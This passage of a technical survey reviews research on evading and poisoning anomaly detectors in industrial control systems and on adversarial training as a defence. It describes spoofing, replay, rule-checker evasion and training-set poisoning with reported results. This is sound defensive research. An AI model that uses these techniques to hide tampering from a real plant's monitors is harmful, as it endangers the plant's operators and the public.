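An attacker with full knowledge needed only 4 of the 82 sensors to reduce the detection rate to 12%. But Erba and colleagues picked the most useful sensors for each attack after seeing which ones an unrestricted attacker altered most often. A real intruder can alter only the sensors they can reach, so the last row of the table is more realistic. The detection rate there is also 12%.

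The attacker's autoencoder also worked against other types of detector, so keeping the detector's design secret would not have helped much. On BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors, it reduced the detection rate of an LSTM from 63% to 12% and that of a convolutional network from 67% to 18% when the attacker could alter every reading.

Erba and colleagues also tested the attacks live on WADI, simulating the tampering in software. The detector caught four of five disturbances when nothing hid them, and none when either of the two calculated attacks hid them. The calculation was fast enough for live use, since the attacker's autoencoder needed about 5 milliseconds and new readings arrived every 10 seconds. However, the attacker could alter every reading, so the test does not confirm that four sensors would be enough in a running plant.

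### Why replay needs nearly every sensor

If the attacker replays earlier readings from every sensor, all the values and the relations between them are genuine, so there is almost nothing to detect. On BATADAL, the detection rate was 60% without concealment and fell to zero when the attacker replayed every sensor, but it rose to 94% when the attacker replayed only 25 of the 43.

For example, suppose the true readings of the two flow meters on one pipe are both 8 litres per minute, and the attacker replays a quiet period in which both read 2. An attacker who controls both meters sends 2 and 2, which looks normal, but an attacker who controls only one produces 2 and 8, which causes the large reconstruction error calculated earlier.

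A contradiction like this can arise between any replayed sensor and any honest one. If the attacker replays m of n sensors, the number of such pairs is

m(n − m).

If an attacker replays 4 of 43 sensors, there are 156 pairs with one replayed sensor and one that is not replayed. Replaying 25 sensors gives 450 such pairs, and replaying all 43 gives none. The detection rates on BATADAL follow the same pattern, at 68%, 94% and 0%. The number of pairs is only a rough guide to detection, because many pairs of sensors in a real plant are weakly related.

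Erba and colleagues conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. This fits the BATADAL results, where replay started to help the attacker at about 40 of 43 sensors. The limit is less clear on WADI, where replaying 70 of 82 sensors (85%) already lowered the detection rate somewhat, as did replaying four well-chosen ones. The calculated attacks avoid the problem by using false values that agree with the unaltered sensors.

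### Signals that no working plant would send

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tried much cruder signals. Their attacker has recorded some normal data but knows neither the plant's physics nor the detector's threshold. The attacker replaces each reading with its long-term average, with random numbers that have the usual mean and spread, or with a replay. They tested four published detectors that do not use deep learning:

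| Detector and test data | No concealment | Constant average | Random numbers | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD, one SWaT level sensor | 63% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Rules mined from data, 43 BATADAL sensors | 47% | 0.05% | 49% | 1% |
| Forecast with CUSUM, one BATADAL pressure sensor | 28% | 0% | 31% | 0.5% |
| SVM, three simulated SWaT sensors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Only the SVM detected every attack except a full replay. The other three models raised no alarm for some signals that make no physical sense.

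PASAD compares the latest stretch of readings from one sensor with the average stretch in its training data. A flat line at the average value is close to that average stretch, and so is random noise around the line. A water level cannot jump randomly from one second to the next, but such jumps barely change the distance PASAD measures.

The second detector searches normal data for rules that always hold, such as what should happen to a level after a pump starts. If all the readings stay constant, the plant appears to have stopped, so the events that the rules apply to never occur and no rule can be broken. Freezing 4 of the 43 readings reduced the detection rate to about 1%. Random numbers did trigger alarms because they included random pump states, which the rules covered. When Erba and Tippenhauer gave the pumps constant or impossible states instead, the detection rate fell to 5%, since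 no rule covered an impossible state.

The forecasting detector predicts each reading from the previous 20, and a flat line is easy to predict. Random numbers with the usual spread set off its alarm, but halving their spread cut the detection rate to 0.5%.

The SVM receives the three sensor readings and their values 100 time steps later, so it can check how the sensors relate to each other and how their readings change. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed the later values, a constant signal was enough to avoid an alarm. When they kept both times but used only one sensor, every signal avoided an alarm.

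A one-class SVM trained only on normal data resisted the same signals as the original SVM, which had also trained on simulated abnormal data. The protection evidently came from combining readings from several sensors at several points in time, which does not require examples of attacks.

A good detection rate on recorded attacks is weak evidence that a model has learned how the plant works, because many of these attacks push readings far from their usual values. A model can detect such attacks even if it has learned only what the usual values are.

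The experiment has limits. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their descriptions, and they could not reproduce the published results of the rule-based one on SWaT and WADI. Two detectors each monitored only one sensor. An operator would notice if the plant's readings stopped changing, and a simple check would also catch these constant signals, though not the replays.

### Attacks that respect the plant's physics

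Since then, attacks have become better at keeping false readings consistent with each other. Early work had already shown that an attacker might need to alter only a few sensors. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reports that Zizzo and colleagues hid attacks from an LSTM detector on SWaT by altering an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors. Jia and colleagues also tested whether calculated alterations could mislead detectors on SWaT and WADI.

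*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reviews newer attacks, including NOAE, which defeats current detectors that examine many industrial sensors together. Another attack, SAAs, searches only among physically consistent readings, because detectors reject alterations that ignore the relations between channels. The review found no study that measures how much a strict physical law, such as conservation of mass, would reduce an attacker's options.

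In Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, the attacker knows the target model completely and also knows the relations that the readings must satisfy. The attacker looks for the smallest alteration δ that misleads the model while keeping

g(x + δ) ≤ b,

where x stands for the true readings, g for the relations and b for their limits. An attack counts as successful only if it meets both conditions. Across data from several fields, including industrial systems, the new method's success rate was between 3 and 48 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. The targets were classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the figures do not carry over to detectors trained on normal data. But a separate check of physical relations would not stop this attacker, who already takes those relations into account.

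*Baiting AI* (2026) describes an attacker that is a learned program. One part chooses small disturbances that resemble normal variation, and another picks the moments when a detector is least likely to react. The attacker evaded the learned detectors in the paper's experiments.

### How much must the attacker know and control?

Assuming that an attacker has full knowledge of the detector is pessimistic but not absurd, because some detectors are open source and an intruder on the monitoring computer might be able to copy the trained model. Attackers can also avoid some alarms with less knowledge. On WADI, an attacker who could read and alter only the sensors on one controller, and knew nothing specific about the detector, still lowered the detection rate from 68% to 45%. On BATADAL, an attacker who could alter every reading lowered the rate to 22% after training an autoencoder on only 5% of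 the normal data, and to 14% after training it on all of the data.

The assumption that an attacker controls all the readings is harder to justify. The pumping stations and reservoirs of a water network may be kilometres apart, and an intruder at one station does not automatically gain access to the others. An attacker who has taken over the central computer can rewrite all the readings, but may also be able to switch off the alarm, and would then not need to hide the attack.

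The attackers in both Erba studies, and the one Zizzo and colleagues studied, can also set each altered reading to an exact value. An intruder on the network could plausibly do this, but someone aiming a laser or a loudspeaker at a sensor has only rough control over the reading. For vehicles, these tests describe a worst case. The attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* instead requires control over when messages arrive, and leaves their values unchanged.

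*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) covers attackers who may know the plant but do not tailor their attacks to the detector. Blakely altered recordings from a simulated chemical process and from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. The alterations included slow drifts, replays, and coordinated changes that keep related sensors consistent. Blakely then tested eleven detectors on the altered recordings at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

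At the second of four severity levels, the alterations go well beyond ordinary operation but stay within each sensor's permitted range, so a limit alarm cannot catch them. On the simulator, the classical detectors reached a detection rate of 100% for six of the seven kinds of disturbance, and the neural detectors reached at least 89% for two. Detection rates fell by varying amounts on the real facility, where the neural detectors had the lowest. Detectors that did better on the simulator also tended to do better on the real facility, but the simulator results could not predict their detection rates there. An attacker may therefore go undetected in a real plant without studying the detector.

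Blakely's alterations were not tested on the running facility, and staying within the permitted range does not prove that an attacker could produce them physically or do damage with them.

### Attacks on the training data

An attacker can also interfere before the detector goes into use, by adding false data to the training set so that the model learns to treat an attack as normal. This is called a poisoning attack. Detectors that keep retraining on new readings are an obvious target. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studies gradual poisoning of such detectors by an attacker who controls a sensor and knows the model's weights and retraining schedule. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) also considers attackers who control several sensors.

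A detector that trains only once is at risk too, because its data may come from an archive that someone has tampered with or labelled carelessly. Ozbek and colleagues tested this in their comparison of 11 detectors on SWaT. Their attacker knows roughly how the detector processes its data and can alter the training set, but not the data used to set the threshold or run the final test.

The training set was contaminated in three ways: by adding randomly chosen attack readings as if they were normal, by adding the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, or by adding noise to some of the normal readings. The contamination amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. For most of the detectors, 1% is about 46 minutes of readings.

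The table gives each detector's F1 score with clean training data, its largest loss under any of the 12 combinations, and the score that remains:

| Detector | Clean F1 | Largest loss | Remaining F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Local density (LOF) | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Angles to nearby readings (ABOD) | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
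| Distance to the fifth-nearest reading (KNN) | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histograms of each sensor (HBOS) | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| Distance to clusters (CBLOF) | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| Robust average and spread (MCD) | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

The three detectors whose scores fell most were among the five best on clean data. In their worst cases, LOF, ABOD and KNN did no better than an alarm that is always on, which would score about 0.22 on this recording. PCA ranked seventh on clean data but had the highest remaining score. Isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a reading from the others, lost none of its score, but it had already missed 42% of attacked readings.

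Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack readings to the training set reduced KNN's F1 score from 0.848 to about 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to about 0.440. KNN's score fell because it flags a reading when the fifth-nearest training reading is far away, so five similar attack readings in the training set can be enough to make it miss an attack. PCA summarises the training set in a few directions, which a small share of attack readings hardly changes.

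The test probably exaggerates the damage to KNN and similar detectors. Because the split described earlier ignores time order, the added attack readings may come from within a second of those used for testing. The result shows that these detectors miss attacks they have already learned as normal, but they might still detect a new one.

The test was mild in other respects. The attacker did not calculate the most harmful readings to add, and the noise had little effect partly because it was small. The data used to set the threshold stayed clean, although *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites a method that poisons the threshold calculation. The ranking also comes from a single recording, and Ozbek and colleagues tuned the settings more carefully for some detectors than for others.

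### Separating the sensors

Limiting how many sensors a single intruder can reach helps defend against informed attackers. Replayed readings from some sensors then contradict the live readings from the others, and a calculated attack can change fewer values. But which sensors the intruder reaches matters more than how many. On WADI, an attacker with full knowledge reduced the detection rate to 12% using only the sensors on one controller.

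Sensors that check each other should therefore be on different controllers and networks. If the tank's level sensor and its pressure gauge report to the same controller, an intruder who controls it can falsify both readings so that they still agree. Operators could also simulate an attack on their own detector to find out which sensors an attacker would most want to alter, and protect those first.

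Erba and colleagues acknowledge that authenticating every sensor signal would stop tampering on the link, but many older devices do not support authentication and are expensive to replace. An intruder who takes over the monitoring computer could still alter the readings after the authentication check.

### Choosing thresholds as a game

If some tampering is unavoidable, the defender can at least limit the damage an undetected attack does. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits first by setting a threshold for each sensor. The attacker, who knows the models and the thresholds, then chooses the most harmful attack that stays below the thresholds.

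In their detector, a model fₛ predicts each sensor s from the others. Suppose the attacker wants to make a critical sensor k read as low as possible, for example so that a controller lets the pressure in a reactor rise. The attacker chooses false readings y′ that minimise y′ₖ, subject to

|y′ₛ − fₛ(y′₋ₛ)| ≤ τₛ for every monitored sensor s,

while altering no more than B sensors. The thresholds τₛ apply to honest sensors too.

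The defender anticipates this response. Let Dₖ(τ) be the total shift in sensor k that the attacker can achieve over a given period, and FA(τ) the number of false alarms in that period. The defender chooses the thresholds τ that minimise

maxₖ Dₖ(τ), subject to FA(τ) ≤ FA(τ₀) + γ,

where τ₀ is the original set of thresholds and γ is the number of extra false alarms the operators will accept.

Finding the best attack is already computationally very hard in general, so Ghafouri and colleagues improve the thresholds step by step. Suppose a hidden attack can shift sensor A by 20 units and sensor B by 5. The method lowers A's threshold slightly, which causes, say, three more false alarms a week, and raises B's enough to cause three fewer. It then recalculates the attacks and repeats. If the possible shifts end up at 12 units for A and 11 for B, the worst hidden attack has shrunk from 20 units to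 12 with no increase in false alarms.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, with five critical sensors. In one attack without the game-based thresholds, the reactor pressure passed its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals within two hours. Neural networks predicted the sensor readings more accurately than linear formulas did, but they often let the attacker shift the readings further. For the linear detector, the game-based thresholds considerably reduced the effect of the worst hidden attack without raising the total number of false alarms. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test these thresholds with neural networks.

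They aimed for about one false alarm an hour. Operators who want fewer would need higher thresholds, which let an attacker change the readings more without raising an alarm. The defender also has to guess B, the number of sensors an attacker can alter, and thresholds chosen for two compromised sensors may offer little protection against an attacker who controls ten.

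## Does adversarial training make a detector harder to fool?

Better thresholds limit the damage a hidden attack can do, while adversarial training changes the model itself. During training, a program repeatedly alters the inputs to make the model fail, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. In tests with images, this makes detectors noticeably harder to fool with small alterations, though still far from reliable. There is much less evidence for industrial sensors. Two experiments on SWaT trained classifiers on altered data, but neither went on to attack those classifiers.

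### Robust training and GANs

"Adversarial training" can also mean training a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator produces imitations of the training data, and a discriminator learns to distinguish these from real data. The trained discriminator can serve as a detector because it has learned to recognise data that isn't normal. Attackers can also use the generator. Feng and colleagues, cited by Jia and colleagues, used a GAN to produce false sensor readings that evaded an LSTM detector.

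Training a discriminator against a generator does not necessarily make it robust. The generator produces whole new inputs, but it does not search for the small change to a particular input that would reverse the discriminator's classification. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector of this kind, OpenGAN, on distinguishing photographs in the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, from pictures of other things. Its AUROC was 0.971 on unaltered images but 0.266 on slightly altered ones. A version that worked directly on pixels fell from 0.818 to zero.

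From here on, "adversarial training" means training for robustness.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model weights θ that make the average error on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for the weights that keep the error small after an attacker has altered every input as harmfully as possible:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(x + δ, y; θ) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

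Here x is a training input, y is the correct answer, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. E is the average over the training data. The alteration δ may change each reading or pixel by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss (the inner "max"), and the defender trains the model to minimise the resulting average loss (the outer "min").

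Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering each reading would make the model's answer worse. PGD moves every reading a small step in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. A common budget for images is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues' attack uses ten steps, it moves each value by 2 per step.

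Training on random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training because random noise usually changes an anomaly score much less than an attacker can. Suppose the score adds up 50 readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplied by 0.2 or −0.2. If every reading changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.014. An attacker who picks the worst direction for each reading changes the score by 0.1, about seven times as much.

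PGD can miss a harmful alteration that a better search would find, so good results against PGD are evidence of robustness but not proof. Proof requires the certified detectors covered in the next section.

### Why normal data are not enough

An attacker can fool a detector by altering normal readings to cause false alarms, or by altering abnormal readings to prevent an alarm. Adversarial training on normal data alone addresses only false alarms, and it can make attacks easier to hide.

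Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe normally differ by at most 0.2 litres per minute, and an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.5. The attacker can then make a normal pair differ by 1.2, so a detector trained to ignore such alterations has to accept any difference up to 1.2. If an abnormal pair differs by 2, the attacker can shrink the difference to 1, and the detector will accept it. A detector without adversarial training could use a threshold just above 0.2 and would still catch the altered pair.

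In this example, the detector can withstand both kinds of alteration only if abnormal pairs differ by more than 2.2. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that altering both groups effectively doubles the attacker's budget.

The training therefore has to include altered anomalies as well. ALOE, an earlier method for image classifiers, adds a second term to the objective:

min over θ of { E_normal[ max J(x + δ, y; θ) ] + λ E_outlier[ max J(x + δ, U; θ) ] }.

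The second average covers outliers, images that belong to none of the familiar categories. U gives every category equal probability, and λ sets how much weight the outliers get. Training pushes the classifier's output for an outlier towards U, even after an attacker has tried to make the image look familiar.

This requires someone to supply anomalies, which training on normal data was meant to avoid. ALOE works only if its outliers resemble the anomalies that the detector will meet later, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider unlikely in most cases. They also found that the two goals conflict in a small two-dimensional example, where altering the normal points during training pushed the boundary outwards and altering the outliers pulled it inwards.

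Training a model to ignore small changes is also riskier for sensor data than for images. A slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so the model should ignore the alteration. But a tank level that an attacker has changed by 10 mm is already a false reading, and a detector trained to ignore changes of up to 10 mm lets the attacker make that change undetected. A plant's detector should therefore be trained to ignore only changes no larger than an error the operators can tolerate.

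### How small alterations affect a plant's detector

Jia and colleagues attacked the LSTM-CUSUM detector described earlier, after extending it to all stages of SWaT and WADI. Their attacker is an insider who knows the detector completely and has placed a small computer between a controller and its sensors.

The attack uses the gradient of the LSTM's prediction error. If a record is normal, the attacker shifts each reading in the direction that increases the error, to cause a false alarm. If an attack is under way, the attacker shifts the readings the other way to hide it. The attacker shifts each sensor reading by 1% or 10% of its range. In some versions, the attacker also falsifies the reported states of valves and pumps, which cannot change by a small amount because a pump, for example, is either on or off.

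| Data altered | SWaT accuracy | SWaT precision | SWaT detection rate | WADI accuracy | WADI detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.40% | 96% | 86% | 71.36% | 70% |
| Sensors by 1% | 52.38% | 62% | 53% | 52.85% | 65% |
| Sensors by 10% | 48.78% | 65% | 58% | 49.88% | 67% |
| Sensors by 1%, valves and pumps | 51.85% | 52% | 50% | 33.28% | 96% |
| Sensors by 10%, valves and pumps | 28.84% | 12% | 84% | 32.23% | 95% |

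Accuracy on SWaT fell from 89.40% to 28.84% because the detector raised false alarms almost constantly. Its precision fell sharply, but its detection rate hardly changed. Constant false alarms can also help an attacker, since operators may switch the detector off. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would do better to change only the sensor readings, by 1%, which cut the detection rate on SWaT from 86% to 53%.

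The rows are not fully comparable because Jia and colleagues relabelled the records after each alteration, according to whether the readings were still within their permitted ranges. The published figures for SWaT are consistent with each other only if about 60% of the unaltered records counted as attacks, compared with about 11% of those with the largest alterations. The alterations do harm detection, but differences of a few percentage points between rows mean little.

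#### Rule checkers

Controllers in many plants also check fixed rules. SWaT's 23 rules are physical invariants, which are relations that the physics or the control design requires to hold. For example, when the level in the first tank falls to 250 mm, both pumps that empty it must be off two seconds later.

These rules caught 88.12% of the altered data. One rule, which requires two pumps to be off when a chemical reading is low, accounted for 71.28% of those catches, while seven rules caught nothing. On the altered data that passed the rules, the LSTM detector's accuracy was back up to 86.11%.

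Jia and colleagues then optimised the attack to evade the rules as well. Their attacker cannot see the rules but can find out whether a record passes them. A genetic algorithm keeps the altered sensor readings and searches for a combination of valve and pump states that passes with as little change as possible. The resulting data evaded the rule checkers, and the detector's accuracy was 39.56%. So the rules, which worked well against an attacker who ignored them, gave poor protection against one who could test data on them.

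The whole calculation took four to six hours for four days of SWaT data. That is at most about 0.05 seconds per record, which is fast enough for a plant that produces one record a second. But Jia and colleagues worked with recorded data and did not investigate whether an intruder could use the altered data to damage the plant.

#### Can a classifier recognise the altered data?

As a defence, Jia and colleagues trained separate classifiers to recognise altered data. The LSTM detector itself stayed the same, so this was not adversarial training in the sense of the formula above. Half of the training records were original and half were altered, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network on SWaT:

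| Trained on | Tested on sensors, 1% | Sensors, 10% | Everything, 1% | Everything, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Sensors, 10% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Everything, 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Everything, 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network trained on 10% sensor noise detected that noise almost perfectly but did no better than chance on 1% noise, so an attacker could evade it by making smaller changes. Training on 1% noise, however, largely carried over to 10% noise. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did better still, scoring 0.99 on all four kinds of alteration after training on 1% sensor noise.

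Results on WADI were better. The random forest scored at least 0.99 in every combination, and so did the neural network when trained on sensor noise alone. The networks trained on altered valves and pumps still failed on sensor noise.

It would therefore make sense to train such a classifier on the smallest alterations that could do harm. But Jia and colleagues did not test alterations below 1%, and their attacker never tried to fool the classifiers. The attack also shifts every sensor's reading by the same fraction of its range, up or down, and the classifiers may have learned to recognise that pattern. An attacker who knew about the classifier could evade it by varying the size of the alterations.

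### Training on altered attacks

In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers partly on altered data and reported 95% accuracy on the real SWaT attacks.

Mustafa and colleagues generated the altered data with the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA). This method finds the reading that most influences a model's answer, changes it by a small step, and repeats until the model gets the answer wrong. They applied it to the SWaT attack recording and obtained 112,480 altered records. They added these to 410,400 normal records, trained three kinds of classifier on the mixture, and tested the classifiers on the original attack recording.

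A detector that never raises an alarm would still score 88% on this recording, so the 95% is less impressive than it sounds. The random forest never raised an alarm, so it missed all 53,900 attacked records. A single decision tree caught 31,973 of them in its best run but only 46 in its worst. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, was the most consistent. In its best run it caught 34,060, about 63%, with no false alarms.

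The paper's precision and recall figures make these misses hard to see because they treat normal records, not attacks, as the class to be found. The random forest's recall of 1.0, for example, is the share of normal records it labelled correctly. If attacks are the class to be found, as is usual, gradient boosting has a precision of 100% and a detection rate of 63%, for an F1 score of 0.77. The two models of Inoue and colleagues reached 0.80 without training on any attacks, although they too were tuned on the attack recording.

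The test attacks were also not entirely new to the classifiers. Mustafa and colleagues did not train the classifiers on the original attack records, but every altered record in the training data came from one of the test attacks. The result therefore does not show how well the classifiers would recognise a different attack.

The experiment also does not measure robustness, because Mustafa and colleagues tested the retrained classifiers on the ordinary SWaT attacks and report no tests against new attacks designed to fool them. The altered data helped gradient boosting find recorded attacks, as extra training examples often do, but an attacker who knew the retrained classifier might still evade it.

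### An adversarially trained autoencoder

Image studies address the question more directly because they adversarially train the detectors themselves and then attack them. Their scores do not apply to plants, but the experiments show what adversarial training can and cannot do.

In *ARAE*, Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020) applied adversarial training to an autoencoder that learns from normal data alone. They wanted to correct the weakness described earlier, that an autoencoder may rebuild unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. One of their comparison models was trained only on handwritten 8s, yet it rebuilt a handwritten 1 perfectly.

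For each training image x, the attacker looks for an alteration that moves the numbers in the bottleneck as far as possible:

maximise ‖Enc(x + δ) − Enc(x)‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where Enc is the encoder. The network then learns to rebuild the original image from the altered one and to keep the two sets of bottleneck numbers close together. It can no longer rely on fine details that a small alteration destroys, so it has to learn what an eight generally looks like. When Salehi and colleagues gave the trained network a one, it produced an eight, and the large reconstruction error exposed the anomaly.

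Adversarial training improved results here even on unaltered test images. With each digit in turn as the normal class, the average AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.959 for the same network trained on random noise. On eights, the hardest digit for both networks, the score rose from 0.891 to 0.924. Training against attacks that maximised the reconstruction error instead of the change in the bottleneck helped less, with an average of 0.964. Salehi and colleagues suggest that the decoder can cancel out a disturbance in the bottleneck, so attacking the final output leaves the bottleneck unstable.

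The network was also tested under attack, with eights as the normal class. At a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, its AUROC was 0.86, against 0.56 for LSA, another autoencoder-based method. At 0.1, it was 0.76 against 0.17. But the attacker altered only the normal images, to make them look abnormal. The test therefore shows that false alarms became harder to cause, but not whether an attacker could still hide an anomaly, which matters more for a sensor attack.

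### A stronger test of robust detectors

By 2022, researchers had proposed several image detectors that were supposed to withstand alterations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested them and concluded that earlier tests had been too easy.

Some earlier tests used very small perturbation budgets, such as 1/255. In others, the attacker tried to make the classifier choose the wrong category, which does not necessarily change the detector's score. OSAD, one of the defences, had an AUROC of 0.813 when the attack targeted its classifier and 0.544 when it targeted the detection score.

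The re-test used a budget of 8/255 and aimed directly at the detection score. Images from CIFAR-10 were familiar, and eight other collections, including handwritten digits, birds and flowers, supplied the unfamiliar ones. Most methods can use several kinds of score, and the table shows one for each:

| Method | Nothing altered | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
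|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ordinary network | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial training on familiar images | 0.771 | 0.429 | 0.527 | 0.232 |
| HAT, a variant that costs less accuracy | 0.789 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.369 |
| OSAD | 0.626 | 0.375 | 0.432 | 0.231 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

When the attacker altered both groups, every earlier method did worse than chance. The large ordinary network was almost perfect on unaltered images, but under attack it scored nearly every familiar image as more abnormal than every unfamiliar one. The best earlier defence, another version of HAT, reached 0.415.

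Adversarial training still helped. A score of 0.3 or 0.4 is useless in practice, but it is well above zero, and training on altered outliers gave ALOE a higher score than training on familiar images alone.

ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, combines several of these ideas. It uses a network that has already had adversarial training to reduce each image to a short list of features. A generator produces imitation features, and a discriminator learns to separate them from the features of real familiar images. Food photographs serve as additional outliers. During training, the attacker alters the familiar images and the food photographs but not the generated features, because altering those made the results worse.

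Most of ATD's robustness depends on the first network. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with an ordinarily trained one, the AUROC with both groups altered fell from 0.693 to 0.029. When they kept it but trained the discriminator in the ordinary way, the AUROC fell to 0.511. A robust discriminator evidently cannot make up for features that are easily changed by a small alteration.

ATD was a large improvement, but at an AUROC of 0.693, a random anomaly still scores lower than a random normal image in about three of ten comparisons. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, ATD's AUROC under attack was only 0.553.

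### Newer detectors

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports much better results without any outlier images. Its method, SaGD, trains on altered familiar images and measures how far a new image's features are from those of the training images. Adversarial training can make the loss change abruptly when the model's weights change slightly, so that training settles on a poor solution. To address this, SaGD also looks for weights around which the loss stays low.

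On CIFAR-10, SaGD had an AUROC of 0.958 on clean images and 0.947 under a PGD attack, compared with 0.942 and 0.796 for ATD. On CIFAR-100, SaGD had an AUROC of 0.873 on clean images and 0.881 under PGD.

The rise in the score under attack is suspicious, because an effective attack on the detection score should lower the AUROC. PGD was probably aimed at the classifier instead, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues had shown that attacking the classifier is a weak test. ATD's own score under PGD is also higher here than in the 2022 test, although the two studies used different collections of unfamiliar images. SaGD may well be more robust than ATD, but its scores under attack are probably too high.

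Even if these results are taken at face value, SaGD still makes many errors at a fixed threshold. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.948, averaged over clean images and five kinds of attack. But when the threshold was set to classify 95% of one group correctly, SaGD misclassified about 28% of the other.

#### Detectors for factory images

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) addresses a more practical task, finding defects in photographs of manufactured parts. Its detector needs only a few pictures of flawless parts. It uses DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, to compare each patch of a new photograph with the most similar patch in those pictures. The anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of the differences.

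The defence leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains a small correction network, using clean and altered copies of the flawless pictures, to turn altered features back into clean ones. This resembles adversarial training of only a small part of the detector. The defence also tests each photograph at several random shifts of up to 7 pixels and takes the median result, because an alteration calculated for one position works less well in another.

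Khan and Krawczyk then tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. It takes the correction network into account and looks for an alteration that works on average over ten random shifts. The table gives the AUROC on three collections, with four flawless pictures per type of part and a budget of 8/255:

| Collection | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Defence, clean | Defence, PGD | Defence, adaptive attack |
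|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 0.975 | 0.258 | 0.977 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 | 0.895 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 | 0.763 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

The defence clearly helped, and its performance did not collapse when the attacker knew about it. But on MPDD, the remaining score of 0.554 is close to chance.

They also re-ran PatchGuard, which adversarially trains the whole network on all the available normal images. Under PGD, it scored 0.683 on MVTec-AD, 0.758 on VisA and 0.706 on MPDD. Full adversarial training thus did better on two of the three collections, although the different networks and amounts of data also affect the comparison. COBRA, another adversarially trained detector, scored 0.751 on MVTec-AD, but at a budget of only 2/255.

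### The cost on clean data

More robust detectors are often less accurate when nobody is attacking. In the 2022 test, ordinary detectors scored up to 0.995 on clean images, ATD scored 0.943, and several of the older defences scored below 0.8. A model that has to ignore small differences may also ignore some that would help it recognise an anomaly.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images to 56 versions of one image classifier, which differed only in how they had been trained. The adversarially trained versions classified familiar images less accurately than the standard version. Among the versions at or below the standard accuracy, those that classified less accurately also tended to be worse at detecting unfamiliar images, with a moderate correlation of 0.38. This does not prove that adversarial training caused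 the weaker detection, but Krumpl and colleagues note that it also brings the classifier's scores for different categories closer together, which gives a detector less information for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Adversarial training does not always make a detector worse on clean data. It improved Salehi and colleagues' autoencoder on clean images, and SaGD scored 0.958 on CIFAR-10, only slightly below the 0.961 of the same network without adversarial training. Adversarial training probably helps on clean data when the ordinary model relies on details that have little to do with whether an input is normal.

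Even a small loss can matter in a plant because attacks are so rare. If adversarial training raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would double the false alarms in the earlier example from about 86 a day. The benefit would be better protection during an attack by someone who had studied the detector.

### Outside the trained budget

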